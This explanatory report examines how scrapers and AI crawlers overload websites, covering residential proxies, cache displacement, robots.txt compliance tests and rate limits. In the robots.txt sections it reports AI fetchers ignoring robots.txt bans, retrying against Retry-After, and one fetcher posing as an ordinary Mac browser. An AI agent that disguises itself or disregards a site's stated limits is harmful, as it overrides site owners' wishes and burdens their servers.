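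This is stronger evidence about AI than GNOME's 97%, because it is based on the companies' own labels. Some of the names may be false, but bots that give no name are a larger source of error. Weinberg's respondents generally thought that big, established companies identified their bots accurately and that less prominent operators often didn't. If they are right, a count of names will overstate the big companies' share of the total and miss much of the traffic from less prominent operators.

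The IP address, a second clue to who sent a crawler, is less reliable than it used to be. Fudzilla reports that crawler traffic from Alibaba's network temporarily knocked out the servers of KDE, another Linux desktop project. Alibaba rents computers to other businesses, so its addresses show who owns the machines but not necessarily who sent the crawler.

Residential proxies remove even that clue, because each request appears to come from a private home. To offer such connections, a proxy company needs its software on people's devices. Some cheap TV boxes come with it installed, and some apps include it without making this clear to the user.

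A very large number of such devices are available. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the proxy-tracking company Spur found proxy software in 42% of the apps available for LG's smart TVs and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that one proxy service, NetNut, had at least 2 million devices when the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to it in July 2026. Many other proxy brands were reselling NetNut's connections under their own names, so a site owner who traced a request to a proxy company might find that its customer was another proxy company.

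These takedowns are also the best evidence that proxies carry a large part of the load. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reports that Google acted in January 2026 against IPIDEA, one of the world's largest proxy networks. Corbet says that this action "calmed things considerably for a few months" at LWN. After he reported the summer attack, a reader passed his report to a colleague who tracks proxies, and the colleague found LWN's address in data on NetNut's traffic. The relief tends not to last, because proxy companies that lose devices buy capacity from their competitors. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Google and its partners dismantled another network, of more than 1.3 million TV boxes, on November 2.

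Proxies also explain why blocking and counting requests by address fail. If each of LWN's 1.3 million addresses had sent one request over two hours, the server would have received about 180 requests a second, and no address would have exceeded any reasonable rate limit. Corbet asks how he could know that a single request for an article from 2010 is not from a real person following a link. Proxies also make location unreliable. Miller concluded from his logs that there was a large scraping operation in Brazil, and according to Fudzilla, the administrators of Pagure, a code host run by the Fedora Linux project, blocked the whole country. If the traffic came through proxies, only the proxy devices were in Brazil, and the operator could be anywhere.

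Even when a site correctly identifies a crawler, it may not know the crawler's purpose, since Google and others use the same crawler for search and AI training. Some of Weinberg's respondents had also begun to see queries that seemed to come from AI search agents. Requests from such agents are AI traffic but not training crawls, so they would continue even if all training stopped.

### The case for AI training

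Site owners can prove in many cases that traffic is automated. They infer that it serves AI training from what the bots read, when the traffic grew and who is known to want the data.

The material the bots read is perhaps the best of these clues. Ryabitsev argues that the kernel's old commits are unusually valuable for training because people certainly wrote them. Models trained on the output of other models tend to deteriorate, and text from before chatbots is now scarce. It is hard to think who else would want a million old code changes. Advertising fraud and password theft, two other common uses of residential proxies, would not require reading them.

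This evidence is weakened by the fact that the bots fetch the same commits from hundreds of near-identical copies, which adds nothing useful to a training set. A company that had chosen the kernel's history for its quality would presumably have noticed that it can be downloaded in bulk. The pattern looks more like a general-purpose scraper that follows every link it finds, which behaves the same way whether its owner sells training data, builds a search index or is just experimenting. Girdwood suggests that some of the owners are hobbyists who can now write scrapers with AI programming tools. In their case, AI would have contributed to the load even if nobody trained a model on the results.

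The timing of the increases only roughly matches the spread of generative AI. Weinberg's respondents dated their first large increases to various times between 2021 and the spring of 2025. He considers this consistent with established AI companies reaching more sites and new ones starting up. But the earliest case came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and a gradual rise over four years would also fit several other explanations.

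AI companies clearly want text, and their named crawlers visit the same sites. OpenAI's GPTBot was the most active named bot on Miller's database, where it fetched about 10,000 entries and used 7 gigabytes of bandwidth. Miller's complaint was about bots disguised as browsers, not GPTBot, which a site can easily block by name.

Collection for AI is the most plausible explanation for much of the disguised traffic on sites full of old, human-written text, but it is far from proved for any particular surge. The case for attributing the traffic to a named company is weaker still. LWN has followed the problem for more than a year, and in *An update on the scraper situation*, from 2026, it still attributes the traffic to "shadowy actors" and asks where it comes from. The customer records of proxy companies could answer much of that question by showing who paid for the connections, though they would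 not identify the final buyer if the customer collects data for resale.

### Quiet sites and other causes

Some sites get bot traffic without trouble. Seven of Weinberg's 43 institutions were taking no measures against bots, and some that had detected them saw no meaningful effect on their service. Spare capacity explains much of this. A server that normally uses 20% of its resources can handle double the load without readers noticing, but doubling the load stops a server already at 60%. Some large institutions have practically unlimited bandwidth, and others happened to have just finished an upgrade when the traffic arrived. Weinberg also mentions systems so fragile that they crashed regularly before any bots came.

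Deliberate attacks can look very similar to scraping. An operator of Blender Artists, a forum for people who make 3D graphics, replied to Corbet's post that the forum was receiving up to 3.7 million requests an hour, or about 1,000 a second. He had first suspected AI scrapers, then decided that it looked more like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server from many machines to shut it down. The Free Software Foundation says its servers have been under attack since August 2024 and discusses AI crawlers together with denial-of-service attacks. Weinberg thinks that scrapers have a different motive from attackers, since they move on once they have their data. "If they wanted us dead, we'd be dead," one of his respondents said. His guess is reasonable for a three-minute surge but less convincing for an attack that goes on for months.

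Ordinary programs also cause outages. Badly designed build systems take Ryabitsev's servers down more often than scrapers do. Weinberg's respondents complained of search-engine bots that sent thousands of requests within minutes, and of bots that seemed to be collecting information about scholars at particular universities. At one institution, search crawlers that used to come once or twice a month now come almost daily. Their visits sometimes coincide with those of suspected AI scrapers, and when the site then fails, its staff cannot tell how much each contributed.

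## Why a machine reader costs a site more than a human one

An automated request usually costs a site more than a human reader's click, because crawlers ask for pages that the site's cache doesn't hold, and on many sites the server has to compute those pages. The extra cost doesn't always come from moving more data. *Semantics Delivery Network* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) puts the median desktop page at about 3 megabytes, spread over 70 or more requests for images, scripts and other files. A person's browser downloads all of this, while a crawler collecting only text can skip nearly all of it. However, most of those files are the same for every visitor, so a cache can supply them with little work by the server.

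### Requests that miss the cache

Mouzeli (2025), a Wikimedia engineer speaking in a personal capacity, explains in *Fifty Shades of Caching and how LLMs Paint it Black* that caches are built around human habits. The popularity of web pages roughly follows Zipf's law, under which the second most popular page gets half as many visits as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. If a site with a million pages followed this pattern exactly, a cache holding the 10,000 most popular pages, or 1% of the site, could serve about 68% of readers' requests.

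A crawler that reads each of the million pages once would find only those 10,000 in the cache, a hit rate of 1%. The other 990,000 requests would go to the origin server. Human visits also keep useful pages in the cache, because a page that one reader has just fetched is likely to interest another. The copy stored after a crawler visits an obscure page will probably expire before anyone asks for it.

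Crawlers also add to the load in other ways. In *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Wildani and Ahmad write that a substantial fraction of fetches by popular AI crawlers end in a "not found" error or a redirect. Crawlers don't usually keep copies of pages as a browser does, and an operator may run many instances of a crawler that share nothing with each other. AI search agents don't seem to check whether a page has changed, either. None of those Chen and colleagues tested sent the date or version label of an earlier copy.

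The best-known measurement of the effect comes from Wikimedia. In April 2025 Mueller and colleagues reported that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, meaning requests that missed the cache and went on to a main data centre. Wikimedia's engineers found this by accident while moving some systems, when they noticed that only a fraction of the requests reaching the main data centres came from programs that ran JavaScript, as browsers normally do. They looked more closely and arrived at the 65% figure.

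If both percentages described the same set of requests, each bot page view would account for about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a human one (65/35 divided by 35/65). This is only a rough guide because, as Müller later explained, the 65% covers bot traffic across all of Wikimedia's projects. The foundation also sees scraping of sites such as its bug tracker, where a "page view" may not mean the same thing. The true share of bots could also be higher, since checking for JavaScript would not detect a scraper that operates a real browser.

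Fastly's comparison of AI and human requests suggests the same is true on a commercial network. The problem is not limited to AI. *Contrasting Web Robot and Human Behaviors with Network Models* (2018) already cited studies suggesting that web robots made caches less effective, when robots made up more than half of the traffic on some sites. AI companies have given more people a reason to crawl whole sites.

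### Crawlers also displace pages that people want

A full cache has to discard something to store a new page. Cloudflare's caches use a common rule called "least recently used", which discards the page that has gone longest without a request. This works well for human readers, because a page that nobody has opened for hours is unlikely to be needed soon.

A cache that makes room by evicting the least recently used page works badly when a crawler reads a site from end to end. Suppose a full cache holds 100,000 pages and a crawler adds 50 new ones every second. After 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, the crawler has added enough pages to replace the entire contents. A page that someone opens every minute stays in the cache because each visit marks it as recently used, but a page opened once an hour is evicted, and its next reader has to wait while the origin server generates it again. The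 crawler therefore creates extra work even after it has left, because the origin server has to handle human requests that the cache would otherwise have answered.

In *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how AI traffic affects caching on a prototype content delivery network modelled on Wikimedia's. They sent controlled amounts of AI traffic through Varnish, a widely used caching program that Wikimedia's caching servers also run, according to the talk *Running Wikipedia on bare metal*. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, the miss rate doubled when AI traffic reached 25% of requests and tripled at 100%.

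These numbers suggest that displacement matters a good deal. Call the miss rate for human traffic alone *m*, so that the rate for AI traffic alone is 3*m*. If the two kinds of traffic did not affect each other, a mixture with one AI request in four would have a miss rate of

*0.75 × m + 0.25 × 3m = 1.5m*

The experiment gave 2*m*. The extra half *m* presumably arises because people and crawlers compete for the same cache space, although the published multiples are too rounded to separate the two effects precisely. This competition also means that the first AI requests raise the miss rate the most. Going from no AI traffic to a quarter raised it as much as going from a quarter to all AI traffic.

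A site owner who watches only total traffic can overlook a rise in the miss rate that doubles the origin server's work. Suppose a site receives 1,000 requests a second and has a miss rate of 5%. The cache answers 950 of them, and 50 reach the origin server. If the miss rate doubles to 10% while traffic stays the same, the cache still answers 900 requests a second, only about 5% fewer than before, but the origin server now receives 100 instead of 50. If it can compute at most 80 pages a second, it could easily keep up before and now falls further behind every second.

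In practice, AI traffic usually adds to human traffic rather than replacing it. If the 1,000 human requests a second continue and crawlers add another 333, AI makes up a quarter of the new total. At a 10% miss rate, about 133 requests a second would reach the origin server. Total traffic would grow by a third, but the origin server would handle 2.7 times as many requests as before.

Measurements on Cloudflare's live network show a less dramatic effect. Wildani and Ahmad compared the hit rate on a single Cloudflare machine with and without the AI crawlers that the company had identified. The hit rate was clearly lower with the crawlers, but they described the crawlers' impact as "still relatively limited". The comparison leaves out disguised scrapers, so it may understate the problem. It is still a useful check on the laboratory result, especially because Cloudflare has little reason to play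 the effect down. The company worked with Zhang and colleagues on the study and sells tools for controlling AI crawlers.

Zhang and colleagues propose that caches protect the pages people use and handle AI traffic under different rules or in a separate layer. One way to do this is to change which pages a cache discards. Wildani and Ahmad name two newer methods, SIEVE and S3-FIFO, that tend to drop a new page quickly unless someone requests it again, so pages that a crawler reads only once displace little else. In the company's early experiments, these methods appeared able to give human readers the same hit rate with or without AI crawlers.

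In the longer term, Wildani and Ahmad favour separate caches for people and AI. People would continue to use the fast caches near them. AI services answering a live question would use larger, somewhat slower ones. Training crawlers, which have nobody waiting, could use even slower storage or be made to queue when the origin server is busy. Separate caches require the network to recognise AI traffic, which it often can't do when a scraper poses as a browser. SIEVE and S3-FIFO don't need to identify AI traffic, since they respond only to how often a page is requested. But they protect only the human readers' cache hits. Crawlers' requests for obscure pages still miss the cache, and the origin server has to answer them.

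### Pages the server must compute

Cache misses create the most work for sites that compute their pages, and these sites can often produce far more pages than any cache could store. Mouzeli lists several reasons Wikimedia cannot cache everything: some responses are personal to one user, many pages exist in several versions, the media files run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes), and every stored copy has to be replaced when the original changes. A cache also normally treats each address as a separate page, so two addresses that differ only in a search setting take up two cache entries.

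The Linux kernel's code site is an extreme case. It has about 1.4 billion commit pages, counting only one view of each commit in each fork. Ryabitsev points out that the site's software can also show each commit as a patch or as plain text, and compare any two commits on request. A single fork's 1.48 million commits can be paired in about 1.1 trillion ways. Offering all these views was safe when visitors were people, who wanted only a few of them, or crawlers that obeyed robots.txt, but a scraper that follows every link will never run out of pages.

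The site runs on five groups of servers around the world, with 90 processor cores in total. Ryabitsev also found that, at any time, 14 to 16 of those cores do nothing but turn commits into web pages for scrapers. That is 16% to 18% of the site's capacity, which he rounds to 20%, and it is more processor time than all legitimate use of the site consumes, including downloads of entire projects. The load comes in waves, with peaks well above the average, and would presumably be higher if a proof-of-work challenge did not turn away two-thirds of the requests.

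His figures allow an estimate of the processor time each page takes. About a third of the 6 million daily requests for commits get past the challenge, or roughly 2 million pages a day (23 a second). If these pages account for all the work of about 15 cores, each takes around two-thirds of a second of processor time. That is very little for one reader viewing one change, but it adds up when a scraper requests millions of pages.

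The same figures show how wasteful the scraping is. At 2 million pages a day, a scraper could read every commit in one copy of the kernel in about 18 hours. Reading the commits in all 922 forks at that rate would take nearly two years, and almost everything after the first day would be a repeat. Ryabitsev says the site is usually still fast for its visitors. The scraping therefore harms the project mainly by permanently taking up capacity that the project pays for and cannot use, rather than by causing crashes.

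### The same material for much less

Much of this load comes from how the programs fetch pages. On the kernel's site, a scraper that detected that the forks were copies and read only one would request 99.9% fewer commit pages, even if it still fetched them one by one. Copying the repository in bulk with `git clone` would reduce the load further.

Bulk downloads can also strain a site when people use them carelessly. Build systems sometimes take the kernel's site down by making many shallow clones at once, each of which fetches only the recent part of a project's history. One recommendation is that anyone who needs such downloads run a private copy of the site's data. Downloading a full copy once takes few resources on either side, which may not be true of repeated partial downloads.

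Crawlers can also be wasteful in the opposite way, by requesting the same thing repeatedly. Wildani and Ahmad cite Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, where AI crawlers downloaded large files hundreds of times a day. A cache handles repeated requests for one file well, so the site reduced the load partly by changing its cache settings. It also limited the number of requests from each address and temporarily blocked some crawlers. The repeated downloads used bandwidth, most of which would have been saved if the crawlers had kept track of what they had already downloaded.

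The load from AI search agents is harder to reduce, because they often need today's version of a page and can't rely on a bulk copy from last month. Wildani and Ahmad report on a model of agents that search repeatedly to improve an answer. In each round, typically 70% to 100% of the pages requested were new to the agent, so an ordinary cache would help little. Hua and Xiao tracked retrieved passages instead of page addresses, and found that 32% to 55% of the passages retrieved for a new query in their traces had appeared earlier in the same task.

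The two results come from different experiments and measure different things, but together they suggest that agents fetch more than they need. Hua and Xiao estimate that the usual method of downloading whole pages and then picking out passages processes 100 to 1,000 times as much content as the agent uses. They call these results preliminary, and some of the excess is unavoidable because a program has to look through a page to find the useful part. Human readers also ignore most of a page, but many AI services download and process the same popular pages independently, so a site may serve a page several times when one shared copy would have been enough.

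These savings would go mainly to the site, while the scraper's operator would have to do the extra programming. Wasted requests also use the operator's bandwidth and computing time, but evidently not enough to make a better scraper worth writing.

### Scrapers as a free stress test

The sites' own software may be partly responsible. The developers of museum-digital, a German-run platform on which museums publish their collections, made this argument after the platform's least stable week in about four years, from November 27 to December 6, 2025. A year earlier, it had received 10 to 30 requests a second, not counting static files. The rate had risen to about 300 by late November, and was often 500 to 700 by early December. The developers wrote that scrapers could be seen as "a free stress test", because they find slow pages that human visitors rarely open and force the developers to fix them.

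The surge did expose some faults. Visitors can view a set of objects on a timeline, and if all the objects date from the 20th century, the site redirects the visitor to a timeline of that century. Until that week, the server kept searching every period since the Big Bang even after redirecting the visitor. Image pages were also inefficient because each one made the server cut out three sections of a picture, and more whenever the visitor zoomed in. The new version sends the picture once and lets the visitor's browser handle the zooming.

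The developers also found that they had divided the server's capacity among about 80 sub-sites by the number of objects each one held, and had never counted requests. They moved the public pages, the museums' cataloguing system and PDF generation into separate processes so that a failure in one would no longer stop the others. These changes would have been worth making even without scrapers, and they help the museum staff who catalogue objects as much as the public.

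Other changes removed or restricted features. When a search finds nothing, the site suggests similar terms, which gave scrapers an endless supply of new searches. At busy times it now withholds these suggestions, along with PDF files, from visitors whose browser language setting suggests that they are scrapers. Some real visitors presumably have the same setting. Ryabitsev is switching off features of the kernel's code site to reduce the number of pages that scrapers can request, and he expects users who haven't logged in to lose some functions. In both cases, the features worked well for the number of people who used them.

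The stress test was also a poor one because the platform had just upgraded PHP, the programming language its software is written in. The server began to fail some hours later. A similar upgrade had brought it down the year before, when there was far less traffic. After all the improvements, museums still had trouble uploading images until the developers removed and reinstalled the image-processing software. The developers' account doesn't establish how much of that week's trouble the scrapers caused.

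Growing traffic can also cancel out the gains from better code. Halving the work of producing a page lets a server handle twice as many requests, but museum-digital's traffic roughly doubled in two weeks. The platform could absorb this partly because it pays a fixed price for its servers, so the extra requests did not increase its bill. A site that pays for computing by use would have had to pay for the test. More efficient software would also do little for the kernel's code site, where each page already takes fairly little computing to produce but there are more than a billion pages.

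## Whether obeying a site's rules would be enough

A site that cannot serve every request can ask some visitors to slow down or stay away. Iaso's experience with scrapers suggests that most of the trouble would end if they all complied. That depends on how many operators already comply and whether many compliant programs together could still overload a server.

### Who obeys robots.txt

In one of the broadest tests, Kim and colleagues (2025) varied the robots.txt files on their own university's servers and used the logs to see how visiting bots reacted. Over 40 days they tracked 130 bots that identified themselves and many that did not. According to the summary by Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, compliance varied by type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. Chen and colleagues add that the AI search crawlers in the study rarely requested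 robots.txt.

One likely reason for the decline is that operators give up more content by obeying a stricter rule. A crawler can obey a ban on one directory and still collect the rest of the site, but a total ban leaves it nothing to collect. Some of the decline may also come from bots that never read the file. Such a bot can appear to obey a mild rule if it happens to crawl slowly or skip the forbidden pages, but any page it fetches breaks a ban on the whole site.

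Most AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt in a test reported in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built two small websites and banned AI crawlers from both. One site's robots.txt file excluded every bot with a single rule, and the other's listed the AI crawlers by name. The team linked to the sites from their own web pages and waited from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed the ban, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and crawlers from Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and crawled the site anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, although nobody on the team had asked ChatGPT about the site.

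Liu and colleagues also tested programs that fetch pages for chatbot users. In November 2024 they asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open the banned sites, and both read robots.txt and stayed out. They then checked the 5,000 most popular add-on apps for ChatGPT, which outside developers write, and found 23 separate fetchers behind them. Only one read the file and obeyed it. Twenty never requested it, one usually didn't, and one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly. The requests came from companies that the site's owner had probably never heard of, though a person using one of these apps might reasonably think that ChatGPT was reading the page.

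ChatGPT's own fetcher, ChatGPT-User, behaved differently a few months later. For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues set up a server whose robots.txt file allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except one directory. On March 28, 2025, they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. The server logged ChatGPT-User requesting robots.txt and then, within the same second, the forbidden page. OpenAI stated in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt.

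The two results are compatible if the fetcher checked only for a ban on the whole site, or if OpenAI changed the program between November and March. We can't tell which from a single log entry. The gap between the seven crawlers that obeyed in Liu's test and Kim's poorer results is easier to explain. Liu and colleagues counted the AI crawlers that found two obscure sites in six months, and most of these belonged to large companies with a reputation to protect. Kim and colleagues counted bots of every kind on a university's servers, which attract many more visitors. We can learn little from either test about scrapers that pose as browsers.

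Cui and colleagues also tested whether language models could reproduce text from news and magazine sites that banned AI crawlers. They gave a model one sentence and asked it for the next. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro came closest, with a near match in 112 of 1,796 attempts. But the prompts for commercial models included the words of the missing sentence, which makes a near match much easier. The sentences also dated from before May 2023 and the list of sites from April 2024, so a crawler may have collected the text before the site banned it.

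A company can also get banned text without visiting the site, by licensing it or using a public archive such as Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of web pages. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a robots.txt file treated an AI company's crawler and Common Crawl's differently. A publisher may object to archive use as much as to direct crawling, but copying from an archive sends no further requests to the site's server.

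### Fetches that start with a user's question

The most recent evidence on AI search agents comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran their tests between September 15 and November 10, 2026. They set up two web servers, one behind Cloudflare with caching turned off and one that visitors reached directly. They gave OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's models the address of a test page and a question about it. Each address contained a tag unique to one service, so the researchers could tell whose request it was even if the program gave a false name. They repeated each test at least three times, with new pages.

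| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the User-Agent | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | None (an ordinary Mac browser) |
| Requested robots.txt | No | Yes | No request traced to it |
| Requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after a general server error (code 500) | 3 to 8 | 1 | 5 to 7, overlapping |
| Requests after a 503 with a ten-second Retry-After | 3 to 4 | 1 | 5 to 7, overlapping |
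| Network addresses used during the study | 235 | 47 | 7,774 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. Their test servers allowed every crawler on every page, so neither company broke a ban. The researchers based their conclusion on whether the logs showed requests for robots.txt, because a program that never reads a rule can obey it only by accident. This evidence is good for OpenAI, whose fetcher identifies itself by name. It is weaker for xAI, whose fetcher looks like a Mac browser, because a robots.txt request from such a browser could have come from anyone. Of the ten consumer chatbot apps the researchers also checked, one requested the file before its first page, five did not, two were unclear, and two fetched no pages.

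Claude-User read robots.txt less than a second before its first page request and then used that copy for 60 to 70 minutes. This saves the site some requests, but a new rule can take an hour to have an effect. The surges that Weinberg's museums described often ended sooner than that, so a ban added when the server began to fail would often come too late, even for a fetcher that obeys robots.txt.

The researchers' servers answered some requests with an error and a Retry-After header asking the client to wait ten seconds. None of the three services waited and then tried again. Anthropic's fetcher stopped after one request, which puts less load on a struggling server than waiting and retrying would. OpenAI's stopped after code 429 ("too many requests"), but after code 503 ("temporarily unavailable") it retried before the ten seconds had passed. xAI's sent its usual batch of overlapping requests,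 as it also did when a page loaded normally or didn't exist.

OpenAI's retries do the most harm when a server is least able to handle them. If ten ChatGPT users a second ask about pages on a site that is answering with code 503, the server receives 30 to 40 requests a second instead of ten. For code 500, the paper gives OpenAI's range as three to eight requests in one place and three to four in another, so the upper figure is uncertain, but either range at least triples the load. xAI's fetcher sends six requests per question even when there is no error. Sending one instead would cut its load on every site it reads by about 83%.

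xAI's traffic is also hard to limit by address. It sent 8,286 requests from 7,774 addresses, on about 1,260 networks, so almost every request came from a new one. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of the requests by hand and traced 38 to hosting companies and 62 to internet and phone providers. Residential proxies would produce this pattern, although many phone companies also rent out servers, and the researchers could not separate the two.

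These numbers come from tests of one model from each company, on two new domains that nobody else had reason to visit. A fetcher may treat well-known sites differently. The numbers also cover the simplest kind of question, in which the user supplies the page's address. Most people leave the chatbot to find the pages. According to Chen and colleagues, Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti (2026) studied ChatGPT and Claude and found that one question can set off 10 to 40 fetches. Those fetches may go to many sites, so the load on any one of them may be small, but the total is still far more than a person would produce by opening two or three search results.

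### Whether a user's fetch counts as crawling

OpenAI no longer says that ChatGPT-User honours robots.txt. It now says in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person starts each fetch. Cui and colleagues report that Perplexity says its user-triggered fetcher does not follow the file. xAI doesn't address the question in its documentation. Anthropic says that all its bots respect robots.txt, including those that act for a user.

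OpenAI's argument is serious, and Masnick makes much the same case. Browsers have never read robots.txt, and nobody expects them to. If a person pastes a link into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, the site receives one request for one page that a human chose. A site that bans the fetch is restricting which software its readers may use to read it.

The comparison is less convincing when the user supplies only a question. The software then decides which pages to open and how many, which is much of what a crawler does, and the user may never learn which sites it visited. Chen and colleagues also say that robots.txt arguably applies to the fetcher because it gives the page to a program instead of showing it to the user.

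RFC 9309, the formal specification of robots.txt, sets out rules for crawlers, which it calls automated clients, and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. One can read "automated" to include any program that chooses its own pages, or to exclude any program that acts only when a person asks. Liu and colleagues also think the standard doesn't clearly cover user-triggered fetches. Compliance would still be voluntary even if the definition were clear.

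Anthropic's practice shows that a company can run an AI search agent that obeys the file. The disadvantage falls mainly on users, who get no answer from a page that the site has closed to the agent. OpenAI evidently prefers to give the answer. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the site's wishes or the user's should prevail.

The dispute has less to do with load than it may seem, because a site that wants ChatGPT to mention it will allow ChatGPT-User in robots.txt, and then receives the same requests whether or not the program reads the file. Even a company that wants its fetcher treated like a browser has little reason to ignore Retry-After when a user prompted the request. That header is meant for every client, including browsers, and a ten-second wait delays the user's request rather than refusing it.

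### Sites that have set no rules

Obedience can help only sites that have set rules for crawlers, and many haven't. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of young software companies on October 7, 2026. Of the 569 sites that gave a usable answer, 467 named no AI crawlers. Eighteen blocked at least one training crawler from the pages the researchers checked, five blocked a fetcher that acts for users, and three blocked a search crawler. Full obedience by AI companies would therefore change almost nothing for almost all of these sites.

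These companies have unusual reasons to let crawlers in, because their websites are mostly advertising and product manuals and they want chatbots to recommend them. Mehri and colleagues, who sell a service that measures how often AI answers mention a company, say their figures don't apply to publishers or to the web as a whole. Bans are more common on popular sites, but most of those still don't have one. Liu and colleagues found that over 10% of them excluded AI crawlers.

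A site may lack a rule against AI crawlers even though its owner objects to them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After an explanation, many said they would like to use it against AI crawlers. Even owners who know about the file have to keep up with a growing list of crawler names, and a rule against one crawler doesn't cover another that the same company sends under an unlisted name.

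Other owners want crawlers to visit, but in smaller numbers or at a slower rate. The robots.txt standard has no way to set a rate, so these owners must usually choose between letting a crawler in and keeping it out. Keeping it out can hurt the site. For example, a site that bans Googlebot to save processor time also disappears from Google's results.

### Many clients within their limits

The Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, tests the water in local streams and lakes and publishes the results for anyone to use, with tools for downloading them in bulk. In *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip*, Hoetzlein (2025) examined 20 days of the institute's server logs and counted more than 150,000 page requests from all over the world. Because the data concern only New York State, he concluded that few of these visitors were people. He estimated the share of AI bots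 at 80% to 95%.

Most of the requests came from bots that individually stayed within ordinary rate limits, but Hoetzlein explains that together they overloaded the server and slowed the site for its human users. When he plotted the requests by time and address, he found that some addresses sent requests around the clock for days, some were active for about three hours a day, and some groups of addresses sent requests in sync.

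The study supports the idea that compliant bots can overload a server, but not as firmly as Hoetzlein's account suggests. His total is about 7,500 requests a day, or one every 11 or 12 seconds. Even a modest server can usually handle that, so the requests must have come in bursts, or the pages must have been very slow to compute. He also inferred that the bots were run for AI companies, based on the value of the data and the bots' behavior, but his method doesn't distinguish a training crawler from one that builds a search index. There is better evidence that bots caused the slowdown, because two servers became noticeably more responsive as soon as he tried the blocklists his software produced.

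These bots were also probably not all being polite. Hoetzlein suspects that their designers kept the rate low because they knew fast bots get blocked. A company that spreads one large crawl over hundreds of addresses obeys the limit at each address but defeats the limit's purpose. Six of the ten patterns he marked came from single addresses, which could belong to unrelated operators who each took a modest share. The other four involved several addresses and look more like one operator dividing up its work. The logs probably contain both, and both put the same load on the server.

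A rate limit fails in both cases for a simple reason. The most that a group of clients can request is

*total load = number of clients × requests allowed to each client*

and the limit fixes only the second number. The small server from the earlier example, which can compute 20 pages a second, is therefore full once 20 clients each request one uncached page a second, and none of them can tell when another arrives.

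The owner could try to set a per-client limit low enough for any number of clients. With 1,000 active clients, the safe limit would be one page per client every 50 seconds. A crawler with no deadline could work at that rate, but a person who clicked a second link after ten seconds would get an error. And 1,000 is only a guess. LWN's attackers used 1.3 million addresses, and at that number the safe limit would be about one page per address every 18 hours.

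A cap on total traffic protects the server, which can refuse every request above 20 pages a second. But it then turns away whoever asks next, including the people for whom the owner runs the site. To give those people priority, the server has to distinguish their requests from automated ones, which is difficult when scrapers pose as browsers.

Limits work better on bots that identify themselves, because an owner can set one limit per name instead of one per address. ChatGPT-User used 235 addresses in Chen's study, but a site could still count all of its requests together. The list that Liu and colleagues compiled contains 21 names that AI crawlers actually use. If each were limited to half a page a second, the small server would compute at most 10.5 pages a second for all of them and keep the rest of its capacity for other visitors. This calculation works only because the number of names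 is small and known in advance. Limits by name don't restrict bots that give no name, and the server has to enforce them itself.

Traffic from AI search agents depends on when users ask questions, so operators don't schedule it. If a local emergency sends thousands of people to ChatGPT with questions about one council's website, a cap on requests from ChatGPT-User will leave some of them with an old answer or none. AI companies can reduce this problem by reusing pages they have already fetched. But a fetcher that sends only one request per question and obeys robots.txt can still bring more traffic than the council's server can handle.

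### How much of the load is misconduct

On some sites, misconduct clearly accounts for most of the load. Named bots sent only about 150,000 of the million requests that Miller's database at the Pratt Institute received each day, and most of the rest came from programs that claimed to be browsers. The Linux kernel's code site has the same problem with disguised scrapers. Both owners would probably have little to complain about if the operators of these programs used their real names and stayed away when asked.

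Elsewhere the named crawlers matter more. About 70% of the requests that Schubert counted on Diaspora's servers carried the names of AI companies. If the names were genuine, Liu's test suggests that many of these companies' crawlers would obey a ban in robots.txt. Such a ban could remove much of the site's load, but the site would also lose whatever it gains from appearing in search results and chatbots' answers.

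Some wasteful behaviour is inconsiderate but breaks no rule. Nothing forbids xAI from sending six requests where one would do, and a client that retries before a Retry-After period ends is ignoring advice rather than breaking the protocol. These habits add unnecessary load, and the companies could change them on their own. Posing as a Mac browser is harder to excuse because it prevents the site from applying even its own limits to xAI.

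If every operator followed a site's rules, the remaining load would come from crawlers that the owner had allowed or never thought to exclude, and from fetches made to answer people's questions. None of these studies measured how large this load is on any one site. Hoetzlein's logs come closest, but we can't tell from them how many independent operators were behind the addresses. The load is probably small on sites like the kernel's, where disguised scrapers dominate, and larger on sites that welcome crawlers and agents. It is also likely to grow with the number of AI companies and the number of people who use their products, even if each operator's conduct improves. An owner who wants this traffic needs a way to limit its total, which robots.txt does not provide even when every crawler obeys it.

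## The Wikidata query service outage of May 2026

On May 7, 2026, scrapers overloaded the Wikidata query service, which lets the public query Wikimedia's database of facts. The service took almost four days to recover. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation said that AI agents it believes OpenAI operated may have added to the load. Wikimedia's engineers discuss their work on a public bug tracker, so outsiders can follow the outage almost day by day.

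### What the service does

Wikidata had more than 117 million items in May 2025, according to Patel-Schneider's *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries*. An item represents something such as a person, a town or a protein, and contains statements about it, such as a date of birth. The Wikidata Query Service lets anyone search these statements in SPARQL, a language for querying databases of linked facts. For example, a librarian can request a table of every novelist born in Lagos. Other websites send queries automatically and show the results on their pages.

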